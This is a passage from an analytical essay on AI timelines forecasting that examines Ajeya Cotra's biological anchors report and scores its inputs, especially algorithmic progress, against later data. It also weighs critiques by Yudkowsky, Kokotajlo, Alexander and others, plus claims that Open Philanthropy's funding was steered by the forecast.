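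Critics of forecasting can also misuse uncertainty. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, complains that many people who found flaws in Cotra's forecast concluded that they could keep assuming everything was fine. Alexander calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. A flawed forecast can be wrong in either direction, and Cotra's now looks too late. The complaint is fair against anyone who treats doubt about a model as evidence of safety, but only partly fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who do want governments to act. Still, their claim that restrictions would increase the risk needs the same kind of support they demand from forecasters, and their essay leaves that argument for later.

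### Reports that suit the institution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, made a different accusation about Cotra's 169-page report in February 2026. Yudkowsky argued that any bureaucracy can obtain a long report full of equations and graphs, and will somehow assign the work to a sincere person whose conclusion doesn't shock the bureaucracy. In an old story, a retired engineer finds the fault in a machine, marks the place with chalk, and charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. Yudkowsky thinks commissioning the report is the $5 part and reaching a correct conclusion is the $495 part, which depends on informal knowledge that is hard to write down.

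Part of this argument is correct. Something is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. If a funder could have obtained 169 pages in support of either conclusion, the length of the report is not evidence for either one. This doesn't apply to the report's reasoning, which readers can check for themselves.

The engineer's client could also tell that the engineer's knowledge was real, because the machine started working again. Nobody can check a claim to informal knowledge about AI catastrophe this way until it is too late. So although the story is a reason to distrust impressive reports, it doesn't justify trusting Yudkowsky's intuition instead.

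Whether anyone steered a particular report is a factual question. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) had already asked insiders about Open Philanthropy, the foundation behind Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports. Yudkowsky's charge was that two beliefs controlled its funding before ChatGPT: that human-level AI was at least 30 years away, and that the chance of ruin was below 10%. Yudkowsky suspected that funding selected for people with acceptable views and researchers knew "where their bread is buttered".

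The replies were mixed. One person who had worked at a center funded by the foundation agreed that those two figures roughly summarized its views in 2020. But they also remembered asking someone at the foundation about a belief and getting no answer, because it didn't want grantees to adopt its opinions. Another person quoted a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky, who said a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI within twenty years was an important reason to prioritize the subject. This suggests the foundation acted on shorter timelines than Cotra's median.

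Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with the foundation or advised it. The hosts took short timelines seriously but didn't want to admit it publicly, because they feared persuading others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If the recollection is accurate, public and private views differed, though not because anyone was trying to please a funder.

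None of this testimony shows an author changing an input to get a more acceptable answer. Better evidence would be early drafts with different results, or a series of revisions that all moved the answer in the direction the institution preferred. Even then, readers would have to check the inputs, because a conclusion reached this way can be true.

It is easy to suspect that social pressure influenced almost any estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think such pressure pushes risk estimates up, because the field attracts worried people and a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. Yudkowsky thinks respectable institutions push them down. Social pressure could explain an estimate of 1% or 50%, so an accusation of steering needs evidence about the particular author more than the other charges do.

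Yudkowsky also challenged the inputs. Commenters had said that Kokotajlo built on Cotra's framework and expected human-level AI around 2030, about twenty years before Cotra's median. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can give either date, people don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters to match it. They may have done that, but if so, the framework did not fix the answer in advance, and readers can see which inputs produced the gap.

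Yudkowsky advised that "I don't know" is better than a lot of wrong claims. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had implied a date anyway. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in 2022 he tweeted about whether children conceived that year would live to see kindergarten. From these, the commenter inferred a median between 2028 and 2030. Both predictions were partly jokes, but the commenter thought it unfair to judge them more gently than a long report whose author had committed to a date.

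## How did the biological anchors report turn guesses into a date?

From May 2019 to July 2020, Ajeya Cotra worked on the report that Yudkowsky attacked, and she posted a draft in September 2020. Its method resembles the 1,000-fold example in the first section, with far more research behind the inputs. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. She then forecast how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how much a developer would spend on one training run. For each future year, the model gives the probability that somebody could afford the run.

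Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck, which lets it use a measurable quantity to address a question nobody can answer by direct measurement. Anyone who shares LeCun's doubts would reject that assumption. Cotra also set a high bar for "transformative" AI, which must make the economy grow about ten times faster, at roughly 30% a year instead of 3%.

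### Starting from the brain

Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra looked for quantities in biology, called compute anchors, that might indicate the size of the task. The three she relied on most in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) start from the human brain. She estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. She guessed that a transformative system built with 2020 designs would need ten times as many. She estimated from existing neural networks that a system of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ connections, the adjustable values that training sets.

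The computation needed for training is then a product of three numbers:

operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra estimated, mainly from language models, that a network with ten times as many connections needs about six times as many examples.

The middle number, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is roughly how long a system has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. It might be a second for predicting the next word and months for running a research project. Cotra called it "my biggest source of uncertainty" and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

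The argument for long horizons is that a transformative system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution gave animals that ability by selecting among them over whole generations, so trainers might also need months or years of a system's experience to tell which of two versions learns better. But trainers may need less experience than that, because they can reward steps that look likely to help later or break a long task into short ones, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

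In one spreadsheet, Cotra assumes that some share of the training examples last one second, the same share of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. If the share is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computation. Nobody had data that could show which share was closer to the truth.

Cotra divided the possible horizons "somewhat arbitrarily" into three ranges, and added three anchors that use other biological quantities.

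| Anchor | Assumption | Median operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes 1,000 times the computation a brain performs by age 32 | 10²⁸ (after an adjustment) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Each example lasts 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The network has as many connections as the human genome has bytes, and each example lasts 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
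| Neural network, medium horizon | Each example lasts 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Each example lasts 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than the evolution anchor suggests | No estimate | 10% |

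### Babies, genomes and worms

A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. That is only ten times what the AI company DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra multiplied the brain's total by 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people. For example, a person would take about 3,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model.

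Even then, the lifetime anchor implied a substantial chance that somebody could already have trained transformative AI for less than AlphaStar's $1 million. Cotra reasoned that a company would have done so if it were possible, so she ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ operations and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

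The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched only through compact genomes that grow into brains, not through all possible brains. If AI researchers could do the same, training might have to set only 750 million values. Cotra doubted this, because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. She calculated that if genome size determined the cost, training a network smaller than a mouse brain to pick up new video games as fast as a person would cost about $2 million. Her ordinary method gave $200 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build such systems, which made the $2 million figure hard to believe.

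The formula printed beside Cotra's $200 million figure gives about $4 billion, because it uses the network's operations per second instead of its number of connections. Correcting this gives $200 million, so the error doesn't affect her result, but a reader could find it only because she wrote out the calculation.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since neurons first appeared, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation that animals performed each second. About 10²¹ nematodes, which are tiny worms, are alive at any moment. If each performs perhaps 10,000 operations a second, together they perform 10²⁵. Seven billion humans perform nearly as much, but for almost all of the time since neurons appeared, there were far fewer humans or none. The number of tiny animals has probably stayed similar, so Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode. The total is 10⁴¹ operations. *What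 Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10⁴⁵, which is 10,000 times the report's figure.

Cotra spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any other. She thought engineers could probably improve on natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations, but she left the estimate unchanged as "an easy fudge" to make up for computation she might have missed.

Cotra set the weights last, partly from the top down. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of compute or less would be enough, and an 80% chance for the long-horizon anchor's amount or less. She chose weights for the four anchors that required less compute, then gave what was left to the long-horizon and evolution anchors. She said these choices depended on intuitions that would vary from person to person.

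### From operations to years

Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, and the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that spending would double every two years until it approached 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the medium-horizon requirement every two years, up to a thousandfold reduction. If the trends didn't slow before reaching those limits, a developer could afford about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in 2031 and 2 × 10³² in 2050. Cotra's curves flatten gradually, so her figures are somewhat lower.

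Each anchor has a wide probability distribution around its median. For a given year, the model calculates the share of each distribution that a developer could afford, multiplies it by the anchor's weight, and adds the results. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer could afford 90% of the lifetime distribution, 80% of short-horizon, 70% of genome, 60% of medium-horizon, 25% of long-horizon and 10% of evolution. With Cotra's weights, the total is about 50%, so that year would be the forecast's median.

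*Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier summary on Astral Codex Ten, gives the report's probability of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The lifetime anchor can contribute at most 5 of the 10 percentage points in 2031, however cheap computing becomes. The rest must come from the low ends of the other distributions, probably mostly the short-horizon one. The total cannot pass 90%, because Cotra assumed that if none of the anchors was enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

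*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution gives a non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ operations. The dates are closer together because the model assumes that supply grows exponentially. While all three trends continue, developers gain a factor of ten on the medium-horizon requirement about every 2.4 years, so a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about seven years. Each factor of ten takes about 3.5 years after spending reaches its limit, and 7.5 years after algorithms do too. This slowdown helps explain why the probability rises by 40 percentage points in the 21 years to 2052, but by less than 30 in the next 48.

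### Where the inputs came from

| Input | Cotra's best guess | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the brain | 10¹⁵ operations a second | Judged, from rough figures for synapses and how often they fire |
| AI's needs compared with the brain's | 10 times as many operations a second | Judged |
| Connections in the network | 3 × 10¹⁴ | Extrapolated from existing networks |
| Examples needed | 6 times as many for a network 10 times larger | Extrapolated from much smaller networks |
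| Horizon length | 1 second to 32 years | Judged |
| Size of the human genome | 750 million bytes | Measured |
| Computation in evolution | 10⁴¹ operations | Judged, from rough animal populations |
| Weights on the anchors | 5% to 30% | Judged |
| Price of computing | Halves every 2.5 years | Extrapolated from past prices |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every 2 years to a limit | Judged, from companies' wealth and past megaprojects |
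| Algorithmic progress | Requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, to a limit | Extrapolated, then slowed by judgement |

Only one input is purely a measurement, and it belongs to an anchor with a 10% weight. For most of the other inputs, Cotra starts from some data and relies on her judgement to go far beyond it.

Algorithmic progress is the clearest case. Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research" on it and had spent less time on it than on the model's other three main components. Her main source was a 2020 paper that compared six image-recognition systems. The 2019 system needed about 1/44 as much computation as the 2012 one to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers could tune their methods to an image benchmark but not to a system that didn't exist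 yet. She chose a halving time of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and expected many readers to disagree.

Over 20 years, halving the requirement every 16 months would reduce it about 33,000-fold, while halving it every two years would reduce it about 1,000-fold. Cotra's adjustment therefore had a large effect, and later scoring found that it was in the wrong direction.

### What Cotra told readers

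In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the report, Cotra warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". She had focused on the framework's structure and hadn't pinned down many of the inputs. In the report itself, she asked people not to post its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter. She seems to have foreseen the problem behind the laundering objection, that people can share a graph without its caveats.

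Cotra published the model as a spreadsheet. Users could enter their own computing prices, spending and weights, and set the rate and limit of algorithmic progress for each anchor. The blank template gave all six anchors equal weight. She also provided a version with her best guesses, a conservative version and an aggressive one. She considered medians from about 2040 to 2080 plausible. The spreadsheet had no entry for AI speeding up AI research, which Davidson's later model added.

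Kokotajlo arrived at 2030 by going through this spreadsheet and changing each value that seemed wrong to him. Yudkowsky suspected that Kokotajlo's intuition came first. Kokotajlo thinks that working with the model mostly changed his intuition, but he admits that it is hard to be sure.

The model estimates when a developer could afford the computation to train transformative AI, which may not be when such AI arrives. The developer might still lack suitable training data, or a government might stop the project. Transformative AI could also arrive earlier if someone found a cheaper way to build it, or if an AI with very uneven abilities were enough to transform the economy. Cotra guessed that these possibilities roughly cancelled out, and rounded 2052 to 2050.

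### A bound on the answer

Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy, found the report useful without believing its details. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers on Cold Takes, he called it the most informative forecast he knew of. In a later Cold Takes post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had raised, but he valued the method for limiting the range of reasonable answers.

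Under Cotra's assumptions, even someone who relied only on the evolution anchor, which gives the latest dates, would see about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. Cotra argued that experts had little basis for confidence that a training run of 10⁴¹ operations would fail, since most of them had never considered one that large. Anyone nearly certain that transformative AI is more than a century away therefore has to explain why that much computation wouldn't be enough, or which of the trends behind the forecast will stop.

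The second answer is easier to defend. Cotra forecasts that a dollar will buy about two million times as much computing in 2100 as in 2025. Without most of that improvement, the evolution anchor would remain out of reach.

The early bound has weaker support. It relies mostly on the argument that companies would already have built transformative AI if they could afford to, which is little evidence about what they might be able to afford five or ten years later. So the report's argument against "not this century" is stronger than its argument against "by 2030".

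In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targets assumptions the report explicitly avoids, including assumptions about how people will develop transformative AI. He also calls the method the biggest influence on his timelines apart from his trust in other people's views. That is a lot of influence for a draft whose author was still changing the numbers, though Karnofsky's conclusion from it was less precise than a date.

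### The move to 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, Cotra recalled that the model's results in 2020 were close to her overall view, but that her own probabilities "bounced around quite a lot". In the update, she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

| Transformative AI by | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Under 10% | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
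| 2040 | Under 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

Cotra gave three main reasons, two of which correspond to inputs in the model. She lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, which reduces the computation required. She also thought it more likely that short-horizon training would be enough, which shifts weight towards the short-horizon anchor. The median requirement for the short-horizon anchor is about 3,000 times lower than for the medium-horizon one, a difference of roughly 8 to 12 years at the rates above, though shifting only part of the weight would have a smaller effect. Her third reason, that AI had progressed surprisingly fast, is evidence about the forecast as a whole.

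She also listed reasons to expect a later date: regulation, the huge investments needed, and the difficulty of turning an AI's abilities into economic impact. Of these, only investment has an entry in the spreadsheet.

One reader noticed that the new probabilities rise by almost 4 points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 point a year in the following decade. By Cotra's figures, if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2040, it would have only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years, which the reader thought was much too low. The reader could make this point only because Cotra had given probabilities for four dates instead of one. In February 2026, Alexander still cited 2040 as her most recent median, and guessed that her timelines had since become shorter.

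## Which criticisms of biological anchors proved right?

The largest source of error in Cotra's forecast was her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, which she had warned readers she had barely researched. Most of her critics argued instead about whether the brain was relevant, whether computers would keep getting cheaper and whether worms belonged in the calculation. The few who questioned her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly did so in passing.

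Cotra's date for transformative AI may still turn out right. By December 2026 no AI system had pushed economic growth close to 30% a year, so transformative AI as she defined it had not arrived. But people can now compare her expectations for how fast the inputs would grow with six years of data.

### Is the brain relevant at all?

Yudkowsky made the broadest criticism in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that knowing how much computation a brain performs doesn't help predict when AI will be invented, because an AI would use computation differently. As one sympathetic reader put it, you can only work out how much computation an AI needs if you know how to build one, and by then you have nearly finished. Yudkowsky expected Cotra's figures to be as irrelevant as those in Moravec's 1988 forecast to whatever method first produced AI.

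Cotra had stated this assumption openly, and Karnofsky's reply quoted her discussion of other routes to transformative AI. If her route works, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by the time anyone can afford that route, either that way or by a cheaper one. A new method would therefore make the forecast too late, but not meaningless. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument and doubted that her route would work. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized network and trained by the methods of the day, would level off at roughly the ability he expected GPT-4 to have.

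So far, the evidence favors Karnofsky over Yudkowsky. The leading systems of late 2026 are still large neural networks, and they are far more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that developers have added new training methods, so nobody has tested the exact design he described.

Yudkowsky also found it suspicious that a 2020 report gave a median of 2050, because it fit Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years in the future. Karnofsky replied that the framework didn't force anyone to say 30 years, since his own median was about 2060 and several people he knew had used the report to reach medians of 15 years or less. But Yudkowsky had also said that, if pressed, he would call 2050 too late. Most forecasters now agree, and Karnofsky's 2060 looks even further off.

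### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework but replaced her anchors with his own probabilities for how much more compute than the systems of 2020 used would be enough. In comments quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he compared the framework to climate scientists' models and thought everyone's timelines should be variations on it. Even someone who thinks data is scarcer than compute could use it, by putting more probability on very large compute requirements.

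GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train. A trillion times as much compute, or twelve more orders of magnitude, would be 10³⁵ operations, slightly above the median for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. She had put 35% of her weight on anchors below that one and 35% on anchors above it or on none of them, so she was giving roughly even odds that this much compute would be enough to build transformative AI with the ideas of 2020. Kokotajlo thought it much more likely. He thought the arguments about genomes, worms and horizons came down to this question.

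This made the central disagreement easy to state, though nobody can run the experiment. It also started a dispute about credit. A critic on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected that estimating the required compute is the hard part, and that Kokotajlo had replaced Cotra's answer with his own. Someone else said Kokotajlo's later models obviously didn't build on hers, but he maintains that they do. He kept her rule that the date is when affordable compute catches up with a falling requirement, and that rule contains no biology.

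### How fast effective compute grew

How long effective compute takes to grow by twelve orders of magnitude depends on its growth rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who checked Davidson's successor to Cotra's model against data from Epoch AI. According to Alexander's table, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computing, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer. They also expected better algorithms to contribute 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimated 3-fold.

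The formula from the small example in the first section turns these growth rates into waits.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth | Years for 12 orders of magnitude | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's forecasts | 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| Correcting only physical compute | 4.7 times | 18 | 2038 |
| Correcting only algorithmic progress | 8.3 times | 13 | 2033 |
| Correcting both | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

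Correcting the algorithmic progress parameter alone removes more than eight of the ten years of error, which supports Alexander's view that one parameter caused most of it.

The exact size of the error is less certain than it appears in the table. Crox's write-up gives growth of 2.5-fold a year for Davidson's original settings and about 12-fold for Epoch AI's data. The same total growth would take 30 years at the first rate and 11 at the second. Cotra's trends for the years after 2025 also combine to give only about 2.6-fold growth a year. Algorithms account for a little over half of the gap in growth rates on Crox's figures and about three-quarters on Alexander's.

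### Who questioned the right number?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model depended on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. If computing gets cheap enough, someone will meet any requirement for it, however absurd. Cotra's spreadsheet gave a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if hardware improved roughly nine-million-fold, 52% if it improved about 900-fold, and 34% if it never improved again.

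Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is a background assumption, like assuming no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date. Cotra's hardware forecast has also held up well, so nostalgebraist's main criticism proved wrong. But nostalgebraist was right to add, almost as an aside, that the remaining 34% came from Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, which was another reason to distrust the results.

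Another writer then misread those figures, reporting that only a sixfold improvement in hardware raised the chance from 34% to 52%, and called the results nonsense. A defender who disclosed being married to Cotra found the mistake. The improvement was actually about 900-fold, or three orders of magnitude. Cotra had spread her probability over about twenty orders of magnitude, so an increase of 18 points was roughly what one should expect. The writer corrected the post. A complaint without numbers, such as that the model was "too sensitive to hardware", would have been much harder to settle.

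Yudkowsky tested the rate of algorithmic progress against history in his dialogue. If the compute needed for a task halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, algorithms improve only about fiftyfold in 14 years. Researchers should then be able to match the best results of 2021 using methods from before the deep learning boom and fifty times the compute, which he plainly thought was false. This was a good use of Cotra's explicit number, but he didn't propose a better one, and readers disagreed about what he thought the usual rate was. Kokotajlo was clearer, writing that a halving time of two and a half years covered only routine improvements and left out the important ideas that arrive about once a decade.

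In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He objected that she used single fixed values for the price trend and algorithmic efficiency instead of distributions, which made the forecast overconfident. Anyone who opened the spreadsheet could see that these values were fixed. Alexander suggests that distributions might have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which would have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithms.

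Cotra's sources in 2020 gave halving times of 16 months for image recognition, 13 months for a standard optimization problem, and 13 to 36 months for some older fields. Even a 13-month halving time is only a 1.9-fold improvement each year, so a distribution fitted to those studies would have given little weight to a 3-fold yearly improvement.

Her adjustment explains part of the error. If she had used the 16-month figure without lengthening it, twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years instead of 22. The other six years of the gap arose mostly because nobody had yet collected the relevant evidence. Hobbhahn was right that she was overconfident, but to correct this she would have needed a much wider range than her sources suggested.

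### Was it only one parameter?

Alexander concludes that the framework was sound and that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". He writes that rerunning Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers gives a date of 2030. Crox's write-up shows that getting this date took two changes.

| Version of Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
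| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox settled on about 2030 after considering a range of scenarios. Crox lowered the compute requirement after judging that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Under Davidson's assumptions about how automation rises with compute, full automation would then need 2 × 10³² operations rather than 10³⁶. Crox concedes that the 2.5% is hard to support with data and calls this change the more debatable one.

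So about half of the correction came from the compute requirement, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could know. This makes Alexander's verdict too generous to the original inputs. Crox's earlier date is also awkward for Yudkowsky, because it came from changing settings in a model derived from the one he had called a trick that never works.

The growth rate isn't settled either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates close to the one Crox used, with halving times of six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how much less compute later models needed to match earlier ones, and finds a 16- to 60-fold improvement each year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter objected that this result depends on a few models, among them Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their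 level of performance.

Epoch AI's more recent best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude take about 14 years at the bottom of that range, 8 at the best guess and 5 at the top. At the top rate, developers would have passed Kokotajlo's threshold in 2025 without producing transformative AI, which would suggest that twelve orders of magnitude were not enough. The corrected forecast looks reasonable partly because Crox used an estimate near the low end of what Epoch AI now considers plausible.

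### Did the strange anchors cancel out?

Alexander argues that the strangeness of the anchors hardly mattered. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Cotra put 35% of the weight on each side of that anchor, so the overall median falls close to the anchor's own. Giving all six anchors equal weight would lower the overall median only slightly.

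This works only for the median, and only if you remove anchors from both ends. Someone who rejects only the evolution anchor would move the overall median to roughly the 33rd percentile of the medium-horizon range, ignoring the overlap between anchors. Most of the 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 probably came from the low anchors, and the high anchors could not offset it.

The LessWrong critic replying to Alexander thinks the cancellation hides a deeper fault. An economist's forecast for next year's growth might have a sensible median but give a tenth of the probability to the Second Coming and another tenth to aliens sharing their technology. The extremes balance, but you would still doubt the rest of the forecast, because the same person produced it by the same reasoning. The critic accepts that rough estimates often work. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random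 directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But if one input has no connection to reality, neither does the product, and averaging several such guesses makes this harder to notice.

That is a reason to check the middle anchor, but it doesn't identify an error. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whose point Alexander relayed in *Open Thread 422*, did find one. Cotra judged how far AI falls short of the brain partly by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. By Schneider-Joseph's account, these comparisons suggested that AI was a few hundred times less efficient, give or take a factor of ten. (Her model used a milder tenfold penalty.) Few of the comparisons had anything to do with the algorithms of 2020, so they would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet Cotra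 also assumed that better algorithms would cut the medium-horizon requirement a thousandfold over 20 years, so the same estimate couldn't be right at both the start and the end of such a period.

Cotra had described these comparisons openly. In the December 2025 exchange, another commenter called the support for them small and fragile, and wanted someone to repeat them for the technology of 1950 or 2000. Alexander, who had written about the report at length in 2022, asked in 2026 whether everyone had missed Schneider-Joseph's point. Readers can apparently take more than five years to see what is wrong with an openly stated assumption.

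Alexander makes his own mistake about horizons by confusing two measures. Cotra's horizon is how long a system must act before its trainers can judge the result. Alexander cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the length of the tasks a finished system can complete. He says events have ruled out the shortest horizon, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and still isn't transformative. But if developers train a system largely to predict the next word and it can then do hours of work, skills from short examples are carrying over to long tasks, which is evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

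### Were reasoning models the expected surprise?

Yudkowsky thought some new method would upset any forecast based on existing ones. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that this hasn't happened, since capabilities have kept rising fairly predictably with effective compute. The LessWrong critic points to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, so that extra computation during use improves the answer. The critic estimates that GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress continued anyway, helped by computation during use, which Cotra's spreadsheet doesn't include.

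One commenter replied that reasoning had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but that running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person. On this view, training compute still determines how fast AI improves in the long run.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Alexander thinks the effect was probably too small to matter in a model that deals in orders of magnitude, but he seems to dismiss it too quickly. He treats the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth as enough to ruin the forecast, and the second rate is about 85% faster when measured in orders of magnitude per year. Points on an index aren't orders of magnitude of compute, but a near doubling of the pace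 could easily matter.

Still, reasoning models are neural networks that run on the same chips and improve with more training, so they aren't as large a change as the invention of deep learning. But they are arguably a new technique that makes forecasts based on training compute too slow. Yudkowsky didn't specify in advance what would prove him right, so this part of his criticism is harder to score than Cotra's growth rates.

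The LessWrong critic nevertheless concludes that Yudkowsky forecast better than Cotra, and Yudkowsky did do better on direction. Alexander agrees that Yudkowsky had a good argument for earlier dates: either current methods would succeed quickly, or people would find better ones before 2050. But there were only two possible directions, earlier or later, so getting it right once is little evidence for the method behind it. Kokotajlo used Cotra's framework and also reached an early date.

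The commenter who inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from Yudkowsky's half-joking predictions also compared his forecast with Cotra's. They guessed that Cotra's median would have been about 2056 for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone. They thought Yudkowsky will have done better than Cotra only if such an AI arrives before 2037, and they gave that a 55% chance.

### Did the date steer the money?

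In 2022 Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. This was a reasonable inference from Open Philanthropy's size, but it was not evidence about any decision. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* contains some testimony but much more inference.

Yudkowsky recalls staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the foundation's view. He says they also told him to expect views like these to govern funding for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. His account is first-hand, but he has a stake in the matter and says he had little to do with the foundation.

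Another commenter, who seemed to know the staff, said that most of the foundation's AI safety money funded work aimed at earlier dates and higher risks than the reports' headline figures, but acknowledged giving evidence for only some of this. The former grantee who had agreed that the foundation's median was about 30 years thought this median made little difference to technical grants. The grantee reasoned that people usually prefer to plan for AI arriving soon because they can most easily influence those cases. That explains why a funder might ignore its own median, but it isn't evidence that the foundation did so.

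The most specific claim about money comes from a commenter discussing a grant to MIRI. According to the commenter, the foundation wrote that it had considered both $500,000 and $1.5 million, and chose the lower figure because of the signal it would send. The commenter had also heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that the foundation feared for its credibility, but this is hearsay. If both claims are true, worries about reputation reduced the grant, and a forecast may have played no part.

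Yudkowsky also accuses the foundation of promoting late dates for AI at the expense of better ones. He says he probably wouldn't have objected if it had labelled the report as obviously wrong but possibly worth building on. The former grantee remembers some communities deferring heavily to the foundation, though more because of its reputation for good thinking than because of its money. Another participant remembers many people in effective altruism, the charitable movement around the foundation, expecting AI even later than Cotra did. The report would have moved their estimates earlier, though it could have moved other readers' estimates later.

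Davidson's report, which pointed to earlier dates than Cotra's, came out two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic might suspect the foundation of holding back earlier dates until they became respectable. The former grantee replied that such reports took more than a year to produce, and that a large, dysfunctional organisation could not have changed course so fast. Like the suspicion, this reply is an inference, but it is a fairly strong one.

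A year after the draft appeared, Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, had a median of about 2060. Cotra's method had influenced him, but even he had not simply adopted her date. None of the people quoted here identified a grant that would have been decided differently if her median had been 2035.

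## How was AI takeoff argued about before there were models of it?

Cotra's model stops at the year when somebody could train transformative AI. The question of how fast AI would improve after that is older, and for more than a decade people argued about it mostly by analogy.

### One project or a whole economy

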